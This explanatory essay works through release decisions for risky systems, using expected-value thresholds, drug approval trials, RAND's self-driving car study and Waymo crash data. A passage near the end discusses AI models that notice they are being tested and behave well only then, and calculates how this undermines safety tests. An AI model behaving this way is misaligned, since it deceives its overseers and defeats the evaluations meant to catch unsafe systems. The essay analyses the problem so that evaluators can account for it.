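# Releasing a high-risk system: weighing an unsafe release against the cost of delay

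## The release decision and its two possible errors

A release decision is the choice whether to put a new system into general use now. The decision-maker can withhold the system and does not know for certain whether it is safe. The system is useful but might do serious harm. Drug regulators have the longest record of such choices, since a drug can kill patients but delaying it can leave others to die waiting. A self-driving vehicle may cause crashes that a human driver would have avoided, but keeping a good one off the road lets ordinary crashes continue. A powerful AI model can help a company find and repair flaws in its software, but it can also help a criminal find the same flaws.

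The decider can make two errors. One is an *unsafe release*, which means releasing a system that turns out to cause serious harm. The other is holding back a system that was in fact safe. The *delay cost* is the benefit lost, or the harm left unprevented, while that safe system is held back.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | Correct: the benefits start at once | Error: unsafe release |
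| **Hold** | Error: delay cost, growing with time | Correct: no harm done |

Much of the literature calls these errors type I and type II, as in statistics, but the labels are confusing because researchers don't all number the errors the same way. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, define a type I error as approving an ineffective drug and a type II error as rejecting an effective one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, reverse the numbers, even though both papers are about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone can market it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also use the terms "errors of commission" and "errors of omission". These are clearer, but they suggest that acting wrongly is worse than wrongly failing to act, which needs a separate argument.

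No policy removes both errors. A regulator can reduce the chance of approving a bad drug to zero by rejecting every drug, as Montazerhodjat and Lo point out, but then it also rejects every good one. So the decider has to weigh one error against the other. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) traces this idea back through the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, writing in 1933, to Laplace, who considered how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The right balance depends on the case. If a disease always kills, missing a good drug may well be the worse mistake. Missing one matters less for high blood pressure, because doctors already have many drugs to choose from.

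"Error" in the table means a mismatch between the choice and the facts, and it implies no blame. Some writers use the word more strictly. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes work on the FDA by Carpenter and Ting, who argue that a drug's later withdrawal need not show a regulatory error if the approval process could not have detected the harm. That approval still counts as an unsafe release in the table, though it may have been a good decision given the evidence at the time.

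### An example with fixed numbers

Suppose a company has finished building a system. If the system is safe, it will yield 1 unit of benefit a month for the next 120 months, after which something better replaces it. A unit can stand for lives, money or anything else in which the company is willing to count both gains and harms. If the system is unsafe and the company releases it, it will cause a one-time loss of 200 units, net of any good it did first. On present evidence, the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe. A six-month hold would reveal whether it is safe, and the company could then release it or scrap it. The 120 months run from today, so each month of holding a safe system permanently loses 1 unit.

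Real tests rarely give such a clear answer, and the probability usually isn't fixed in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The 5% in the example applies to a system that already exists and has its safeguards in place, so the only remaining decision is whether to release it.

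### How the errors differ

Harm from an unsafe release can arrive all at once, while the cost of delay builds up over time, reaching 1 unit after a month in the example and 6 after half a year. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models AI release in the same way, with benefits and ordinary harms accumulating over time and a separate one-time loss for irreversible damage. This difference in timing makes delay easy to underrate, since no single month of it looks decisive. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the colorectal cancer drug Eloxatin reached American patients in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had approved it, though presumably nobody at the FDA ever made a single decision to wait that long.

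Delaying a safe system is also the smaller error. The company would lose at most 120 units, even if it never released the system, compared with the 200 at stake in an unsafe release. But the system is 19 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, so a cautious company is far more likely to make the smaller error.

Before a release, nobody can name the victims of either error. Afterwards, the victims of an unsafe release can be identified, but the number of victims of delay can only be estimated. Some of the patients who died last year would have lived with the drug, but no one can say which. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the agency, attributes a bias towards withholding drugs to this difference. Officials may see the victims of a harmful drug they approved on television, but they will probably never see the people harmed by their holding back a good one.

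Psychologists have studied a related pattern, the identifiable victim effect. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for a named six-year-old's operation but barely react to a budget cut that slightly raises hospital deaths. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) asked people to rate how important it was to save the victims in various scenarios. Of the four possible causes they tested, the share of the endangered group that a rescue could save mattered most, more than vivid detail about the victims. Later replications with much larger samples found the effect on charitable giving weak or absent. Jenni and Loewenstein also note that people focus more on responsibility and blame when they judge a risk after the event. The point about officials therefore does not depend on the charity findings, because an official has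 reason to fear blame however donors behave.

The victims of delay are sometimes visible. AIDS patients, who knew they were among those waiting for drugs, and their supporters staged a protest called Seize Control of the FDA on 11 October 1988. Two weeks later, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The timing suggests that its decisions had always depended partly on which victims were visible, which is a poor reason for weighing one death above another.

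In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's simplest case, a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its good effects and lowers it by *r* through its bad ones. A patient who only wants to stay alive should take it whenever *i* is greater than *r*. A patient who considers being killed by a drug *w* times as bad as dying for lack of it should take it only when *i* is greater than *w* times *r*. If *w* is 1.5, it takes a 15% chance of rescue to balance a 10% risk of death from the treatment. They favour a *w* of 1. Zeckhauser had faced such a choice when his wife had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors were reluctant to do a bone marrow transplant that killed 4% of patients, but when pressed for the gain in survival, they guessed 10%. She had the transplant and recovered.

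The last difference is how easily the decider can undo each choice. A step or loss is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it later without unacceptable expense or harm. The decider can end a hold at any time. A release is often harder to reverse, to a degree that depends on the system. A manufacturer can pull a drug from pharmacies but cannot remove it from people who have already taken it. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off access. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and Commey counts this as a drawback of open release because no one can recall the copies. Holding therefore has a value beyond the harm it prevents. Economists call this option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

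Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm, so holding is not a safe default. A hold can be lifted later, but by then someone who needed the system may already have died. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

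Releasing a system also produces evidence that withholding it may not produce. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite figures showing that, of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired the agency's most prominent safety warning and 16 left the market. Those errors came to light because people were taking the drugs. Wrongly withholding a good drug produces no comparable evidence, so a regulator can keep making that error for years without learning of it.

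### Holding and refusing for good

To *hold* is to not release now but keep the option of releasing later, which refusing for good gives up. The two look identical on the day of the decision, and in the example both avoid the loss of 200 units if the system is unsafe. If it is safe, holding for six months loses 6 units, while refusing for good loses 120.

Writers on the subject often confuse the question of whether to release a system with the question of when, or study only one of them. Of the studies reviewed in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, ten mainly measured how fast the agency decided, while most of the others examined only whether it approved a drug. According to the review, a finding about speed need not hold for approval. In AI, the question left out is when to release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Oracle's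 Gambit* that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must be withheld, but don't specify when and in what order people should get a model that passes.

Some mistaken refusals should have been holds pending more data. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* describes better drugs failing to win approval because the data were still immature when the regulator reviewed them. Immature data justify another review later, but they are a weak reason for a permanent refusal.

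Anthropic provides a current example of a hold. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, described both errors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. On 30 November the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This is a hold because better safeguards would remove the stated reason for it. A hold with no such condition and no review date can become a refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. In the example, 20 consecutive six-month holds would take up all 120 months.

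### What releasing now is worth

The 5% reflects the current evidence, so new evidence should change it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a patient who knows nothing about a treatment and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. For this patient, the chance that the treatment works the first time is 50%. One success raises the chance for the next attempt to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 33%. If the 50% were instead based on 200 earlier cases, half of them successes, one more success would barely change it. The hold in the example is an extreme case of such updating because after six months the 5% becomes either 0 or 100%.

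Time matters in two other ways. *Discounting* means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a rate of 0.5% a month, a benefit of one unit a month for 120 months is worth about 90 units today, while an immediate loss of 200 stays at 200, so discounting weakens the case for releasing this system at all. The example doesn't include discounting. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is useful for events with no set date, such as a rival's release or the discovery of a flaw. In Commey's baseline, well-equipped adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1 divided by the rate, which here is a little over a year.

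To combine the chances with the sizes, the company can use *expected value*: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) treats drug approval in this way, as two possible acts in two possible states of affairs, and notes that approving a drug is only an act. The regulator need not be convinced that the drug works. For the company, releasing now comes to

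0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 200 = 114 − 10 = 104 units.

The company will either gain 120 units or lose 200, and 104 is the average over many such gambles. If the company gave harm from its own release 1.5 times as much weight, the average would fall only to 99.

Never releasing the system yields nothing, so releasing it now is much better, and would remain better as long as the probability that it is unsafe was below a certain level, the release threshold. The six-month hold is a stronger alternative. It would remove the 5% chance of losing 200 units, but in the other 95% of cases the company would lose six months of use of a system that was already safe.

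## Setting the level of risk at which to release

The six-month hold is worth 0.95 × 114 = 108.3 units, because the company would get 114 months of use from a safe system and would scrap an unsafe one. That is only 4.3 units more than the 104 from releasing now. If the system were a little less likely to be unsafe, releasing now would be better.

To find the release threshold, the decider compares releasing with one alternative, such as holding for six months or refusing for good. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe. *D* is the delay cost, meaning how much worse the alternative turns out than releasing if the system is safe. *L* is the loss, meaning how much worse releasing turns out than the alternative if the system is unsafe. Releasing gains *D* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so it is the better choice when

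(1 − p) × D > p × L.

Solving for *p* gives

p < D / (D + L).

The rule is often easier to use as odds. The company should release if p / (1 − p) is less than D / L. For the six-month hold, D / L is 6/200, or about 1 to 33. A 5% chance of being unsafe is odds of 1 to 19, which is higher than 1 to 33, so the company should hold. Only the ratio of D to L matters, so a system with ten times the benefits and ten times the harm has the same threshold.

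This rule is based on statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In this theory, a decision-maker chooses the act with the smallest expected loss. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978), a review of early medical uses, cites a 1975 paper by the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who turned the theory into a rule for treating patients.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains how to calculate how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a net benefit *B*, and treating one who doesn't have it brings a net harm *H*. If *p* is the probability of disease, treating and not treating are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × H, so the doctor should treat when *p* is above 1 / (1 + B/H). The company acts below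 its threshold rather than above it because its *p* is the chance that acting will do harm, while the doctor's is the chance that acting will help. If releasing a safe system brings a net benefit of 120 and releasing an unsafe one brings a net harm of 200, then by the same formula, the company should release a system that is more than 62.5% likely to be safe, or less than 37.5% likely to be unsafe.

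In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. The company's decision also has two thresholds. Suppose we change the example so that the six-month review itself costs 2 units. The company should then release at once if *p* is below 3.9%, hold and test if it is between 3.9% and 98.2%, and refuse without testing only if it is above 98.2%. When a test is cheap and reliable, refusing without testing makes sense only for a system that is almost certainly unsafe.

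Doctors have not widely adopted the model. Djulbegovic and colleagues say its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They attribute this partly to people not maximising expected value and partly to mistakes in applying the model.

### One system, several thresholds

A system has no single release threshold, because *D* depends on the alternative. In the example, *L* stays at 200, and the threshold changes as follows if each hold ends with a clear answer.

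| Alternative to releasing now | D, in units | Release if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for 1 month | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hold for 6 months | 6 | 6/206 = 2.9% |
| Hold for 12 months | 12 | 5.7% |
| Hold for 24 months | 24 | 10.7% |
| Refuse for good | 120 | 120/320 = 37.5% |

At 5%, releasing now is much better than never releasing and slightly better than waiting twelve months, but worse than waiting six. The company should be willing to wait up to about ten and a half months for the answer.

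I think much of the disagreement about releases comes from mixing up these rows.

Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to release. One compares release with refusal and points out that 5% is far below the 37.5% threshold and that releasing is worth 104 units. The other compares release with a short hold and replies that 5% is above the 2.9% threshold, so the company should wait. Both are right, but each may conclude that the other is reckless or timid.

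Because of this mix-up, supporters of release sometimes count the loss from a permanent refusal against a short hold, which in the example means counting 120 units instead of 6. Opponents sometimes argue for refusing a system for good because it doesn't meet the 2.9% standard, which would lose 104 units on average.

People may also disagree about which row applies. Someone who expects the company to extend a six-month hold to two years should use a threshold of 10.7%. People who seem to disagree about risk may therefore actually disagree about whether the reviewers will finish on time.

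The thresholds for holding also depend on the company getting an answer from the hold. If the company waited six months, learned nothing and then released anyway, it would get 0.95 × 114 − 0.05 × 200 = 98.3 units, which is worse than releasing at once.

### Estimating the two costs

*D* and *L* should include only what the decision changes. They should exclude money already spent on development, which is gone either way, and any benefit that people would get from another source. If users of the company's system could get 0.4 units a month from an existing product while they waited, a six-month hold would deprive them of 3.6 units instead of 6, and the threshold would fall from 2.9% to 1.8%.

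Advocates of a new technology easily overlook other ways to prevent the same harm. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) criticises the promoters of self-driving cars for presenting them as the sole solution to road deaths and drawing attention away from other ways to make traffic safer. Delaying self-driving cars does not cause deaths that safer roads or better brakes would prevent anyway, but these measures reduce *D* only to the extent that somebody will actually adopt them.

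Harm that the system would have prevented belongs in *D*, even though nobody blames the decider for it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Comparing a self-driving car with a perfect driver leaves the deaths it would have prevented out of *D*.

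Both costs also have to be in the same unit. Risk managers often use lives. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, for an expected loss of one life. To weigh that life against the cost of a safety improvement, managers must convert lives into money or money into lives. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where taking costs into account requires someone to put an economic value on preventing an illness and on the harm from side effects. Setting these values is uncomfortable, but someone who decides without setting them is still making the trade at an unstated rate.

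A single total can leave out things that people reasonably care about. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a hypothetical case in which automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Counting only total deaths, the cars save 30,000 lives a year. Anyone who objects to this result should say whether they would give some deaths more weight than others or set a separate limit on that kind of harm.

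Double counting is a less obvious error. The formula requires *L* to stay the same whatever *p* is, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show how medical users break this requirement. A patient who has had a blood clot may take a drug to prevent another. If the doctor defines the disease as a new clot and also measures the drug's benefit in clots prevented, the risk of a clot enters the calculation twice. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify the drug. This threshold is the drug's rate of harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug caused serious bleeding in 4% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, a patient who considered bleeding and a clot equally bad should take it when the risk of a clot was above 5%. The threshold would be 10% for a patient who considered bleeding twice as bad.

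The company could make a similar mistake. Suppose its loss of 200 is an average, because an unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 2,000. The company can multiply the 5% chance that the system is unsafe by 200, or the 0.5% chance of a disaster by 2,000. Either way, the expected harm is 10 units. But if one team reports the 0.5% and another reports the 200, the company will calculate an expected harm of 1 unit, a tenth of the correct figure.

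Since nobody knows *D* and *L* exactly, the company should check how far off its estimates can be before the decision changes. At 5%, the six-month hold remains better than releasing as long as *L* is more than 114 units, so *L* could be 40% below the estimate of 200 without changing the decision. Releasing remains better than refusing for good until *L* reaches 2,280, more than eleven times the estimate. The company can therefore be much surer that it should not abandon the system than that it should hold it. Giving harm from its own release 1.5 times as much weight, as some patients in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's account might, lowers the six-month threshold to 2.0% and the threshold against refusal to 28.6%, but the decision stays the same. This check works only if the company can put some upper limit on *L*.

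### Self-driving cars: release early or wait?

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm caused by delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation. They compared letting consumers use self-driving cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the model they used, which calculates annual road deaths in a future with automated vehicles and in one without them. The user chooses how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt automated ones, and how much extra travel these cause. The user also chooses how safe the automated cars are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road. The model takes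 all of these as assumptions and does not predict them. Including the improvement in ordinary cars partly answers Bailey and Erickson.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes results from the 500 scenarios the researchers ran. Over about 15 years, releasing at 10% saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all conditions. Over about 30 years, it saved more in every condition they explored, in many cases by over half a million lives. Waiting did about as well only if the cars could improve rapidly without being in wide use, which the researchers thought implausible.

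RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 20-year hold leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. The first cars would directly prevent very few of those deaths. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of the miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would prevent nearly 27,000. Early release saves so many lives in the model because much safer cars come into wide use sooner.

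The study estimates *D* but provides little evidence about *p*, since each scenario assumes how safe the cars are. It also leaves out much of *L*. Kalra thought a backlash against a crash could halt the industry. She favored something between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect, which people who cite the study as a case for releasing at 10% tend not to mention. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but said this had no influence on the report.

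### What happened instead

By late 2026, events had differed from both scenarios. Consumers did not start buying slightly safer driverless cars in 2020. Waymo, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and expanded it gradually. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes the company's plan to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, by the end of 2027.

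The cars also seem to be much more than 10% safer. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

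Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked the record independently in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers kept only the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was slightly higher than the human rate.

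These results do not cover freeways or snow, and they compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. They also count crashes per vehicle mile, which may be the wrong measure for a release decision because the cars drive some miles empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If each mile of a passenger's journey takes two vehicle miles, a crash rate 68% lower per vehicle mile is only 36% lower per passenger mile. The 36% figure is relevant for someone who would otherwise have driven, but not for someone who would have taken a taxi, since taxis also drive around empty.

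On most of these measures Waymo's cars are closer to RAND's strict standards than to its lenient one, so the argument over releasing at 10% hardly applies to them. Pausing them now would also do far less harm than RAND's totals suggest. When its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, stopping the fleet for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, so any large harm from delay would come mostly from slowing the fleet's future growth.

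### Learning and backlash

Critics can object that RAND's result depends on the assumptions that putting cars on the road early makes them improve faster and that an early crash would not set the technology back.

The evidence on learning is mildly favourable. Between 2023 and 2024, as Waymo's mileage grew rapidly, its crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' data fell from 1.53 to 0.96 per million miles in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall may be due to chance. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell.

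Waymo's longer record is mixed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in serious injuries over the first 56 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reports a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes after 220 million. But the reduction in all injury crashes has stayed at 82% since 170 million miles. The cars were moving into new areas during that time, which could hide some improvement. None of these figures shows that public use caused the improvement, because engineers were also changing the cars and their software.

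RAND's conclusion depends only partly on learning. In the early-release scenario, the cars become 90% safer by 2035. If developers could reach that level just as quickly through private testing, the strict policy would release the cars in 2035 instead of 2040. It would still hold them back for 15 years and delay adoption.

Crashes have caused backlash, but mostly against individual companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. Waymo continued operating, and drove nearly 40 million of its 50 million driverless miles in the study period in 2024, the year after the Cruise crash.

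The release formula can show how likely a general backlash would have to be to change RAND's answer. Suppose an early crash could shut the technology down so that it saved no lives up to 2070, while late release carried no such risk. Compared with late release, early release would save 520,000 more lives if the crash did not happen and 580,000 fewer if it did. Waiting would be better only if the chance of such a crash were above 520,000 / 1,100,000, or 47%. It is hard to believe that a 50-year shutdown is that likely. But RAND also found conditions in which waiting led to few additional deaths. If it led to only 20,000, with the same 580,000 lives at stake, a 3.3% chance of such a shutdown would justify waiting. The backlash objection is therefore strongest where cars can improve quickly without public use.

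Waymo had a more limited setback in 2026. In August a California regulator let the company expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into two new markets (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the state ordered it off California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The published comparisons with human drivers provide no evidence either way about freeways, so a low *p* for city streets did not establish a low *p* for freeways, and the decision to use them needed its own estimate.

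Crash records also come too late to inform the first release decision. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving a car's reliability from deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so Waymo's having none over that distance is weak evidence about its death rate. In 2020, when the company opened its Phoenix service to the public, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Human drivers would average about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. Any estimate of *p* then had to come mainly from supervised driving and other tests.

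## How strict the safety test should be

At 5%, the company should hold, but a little reassuring evidence would make releasing at once the better choice. Suppose it can first run a test that is free and takes almost no time. Unlike the six-month hold, the test sometimes gives the wrong answer.

A safety test can mistakenly clear an unsafe system (a *false pass*) or flag a safe one (a *false alarm*). Most tests produce a score, so somebody has to choose the cut-off at which a system fails. Unsafe systems tend to have worse scores, but some safe systems score badly and some unsafe ones score well. A stricter cut-off catches more unsafe systems but also flags more safe ones.

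The table shows this trade-off for a test whose scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A false pass costs the company 200 units, while a false alarm costs 6 because a flagged system goes into the six-month hold.

| Unsafe systems caught | Safe systems flagged | Average loss from false passes | Average loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
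| 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 58% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

On the same measure, holding without a test loses 5.7 units and releasing without one loses 10. The best cut-off is close to the one in the third row. A stricter cut-off that catches 99% of unsafe systems also needlessly holds more than half of the safe ones.

The best cut-off follows from the release threshold. To bring the odds of danger from 1 to 19 down to the threshold of about 1 to 33, the evidence must favour safety by a factor of

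p / (1 − p) × L / D = 1/19 × 200/6 ≈ 1.75.

The company should pass a system if its score is at least 1.75 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

*D* in this formula depends on what happens after a system fails the test. If the company scrapped every system that failed, a false alarm would cost 120 units instead of 6. The best cut-off would then catch only 47% of unsafe systems and flag 1.4% of safe ones. A strict test makes sense for this company because a failed system is only held for a short time.

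More evidence can reduce both errors. With twice as much independent evidence, the test could catch 96% of unsafe systems while still flagging 10% of safe ones. But collecting evidence usually takes time, which adds to the cost of delay.

### What a pass or a fail tells the company

The test in the second row catches 80% of unsafe systems and flags 10% of safe ones. Its cut-off isn't quite the best, but the numbers are simple. Out of 1,000 systems like the company's, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The test passes 10 unsafe systems and 855 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 10/865, or 1.2%, chance of being unsafe. This is below the 2.9% threshold, so the company should release a system that passes.

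The test flags 40 unsafe systems and 95 safe ones, so a fail raises the probability that a system is unsafe to 40/135, or 29.6%. The company should then hold the release but not scrap the system, because 29.6% is below the 37.5% threshold for refusing for good. It would be worth waiting up to 84 months for a clear answer after a fail, but only a little over two months after a pass.

Releasing after a pass and holding after a fail yields 111.4 units on average. Holding without the test yields 108.3, so the test is worth about 3 units, or three months of use.

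### Systems that behave differently under test

These figures assume that an unsafe system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Such a difference can also arise without anyone programming it. By 2026, evaluators had found that some advanced AI models often wrote that they suspected they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they would behave in use.

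Suppose that half of the unsafe systems can detect the company's test and behave well during it. The test then catches 40% of unsafe systems instead of 80%. Of the 1,000 systems, it passes 30 unsafe ones and the same 855 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 3.4% chance of being unsafe, which is above the threshold. A safe system is now only 1.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, short of the 1.75 times that the company needs, so the company should delay release whatever the result. For a pass to justify release, the test would have to catch at least 49% of unsafe systems.

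A company that still believed the 80% figure would release after a pass. It would get 107.4 units on average, less than if it had held without running the test.

The company would get little warning from the test results. The share of systems that fail would drop from 13.5% to 11.5%, too small a change for a developer with only a few systems to notice. Repeating the test would not help much either, because further rounds might catch the five unsafe systems that passed by luck but would never catch the 25 that detect the test. However many times a system passed, the probability that it was unsafe would never fall below 2.8%, which is barely under the threshold. To do better, the company would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of the system in ordinary use or an inspection of how it works inside.

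### How often to approve a drug that doesn't work

Drug regulators usually set the cut-off by convention. A company designs its trial so that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. It then recruits enough patients to keep the chance of missing an effective drug to 10% or 20%. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) call the 2.5% cut-off "purely arbitrary" and attribute it mostly to history.

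The alternative is to choose both error rates together to minimise their combined harm. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* credits this proposal to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley and applies it to a drug trial for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each group. If approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best error rates are 3.6% for approving a useless drug and 15.3% for rejecting a good one. The researchers had designed the trial for rates of 2.5% and 20%.

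Montazerhodjat and Lo made the most ambitious attempt to put real costs into this calculation. In their model, a drug either works or has no benefit and harmful side effects, and each possibility has a 50% chance. A trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. *N* is the number of people with the disease. Approving an ineffective drug costs each of them c₁, and rejecting an effective one costs each of them c₂. If α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one, the best trial has the values of *n* and α that minimise

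α × N × c₁ + β × N × c₂ + n × c₁ + γ × n × N × c₂.

The first two terms are the harms from a wrong decision. The third is the harm to trial patients who take an ineffective drug. The last is the harm from delay, because a larger trial takes longer and everyone with the disease has to wait for it to finish. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug.

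They estimated c₁ and c₂ from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which rates the severity of illnesses from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. To estimate c₂ for each disease, they added the deaths to the years lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave a c₁ of 0.07, which they used for every drug. These are some of their results for 25 diseases.

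| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Patients with pancreatic cancer have little to lose from a useless drug and much to lose from missing a good one, so their trials should be smaller and much more lenient. In the version of the analysis that Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov in 2019, the optimal limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

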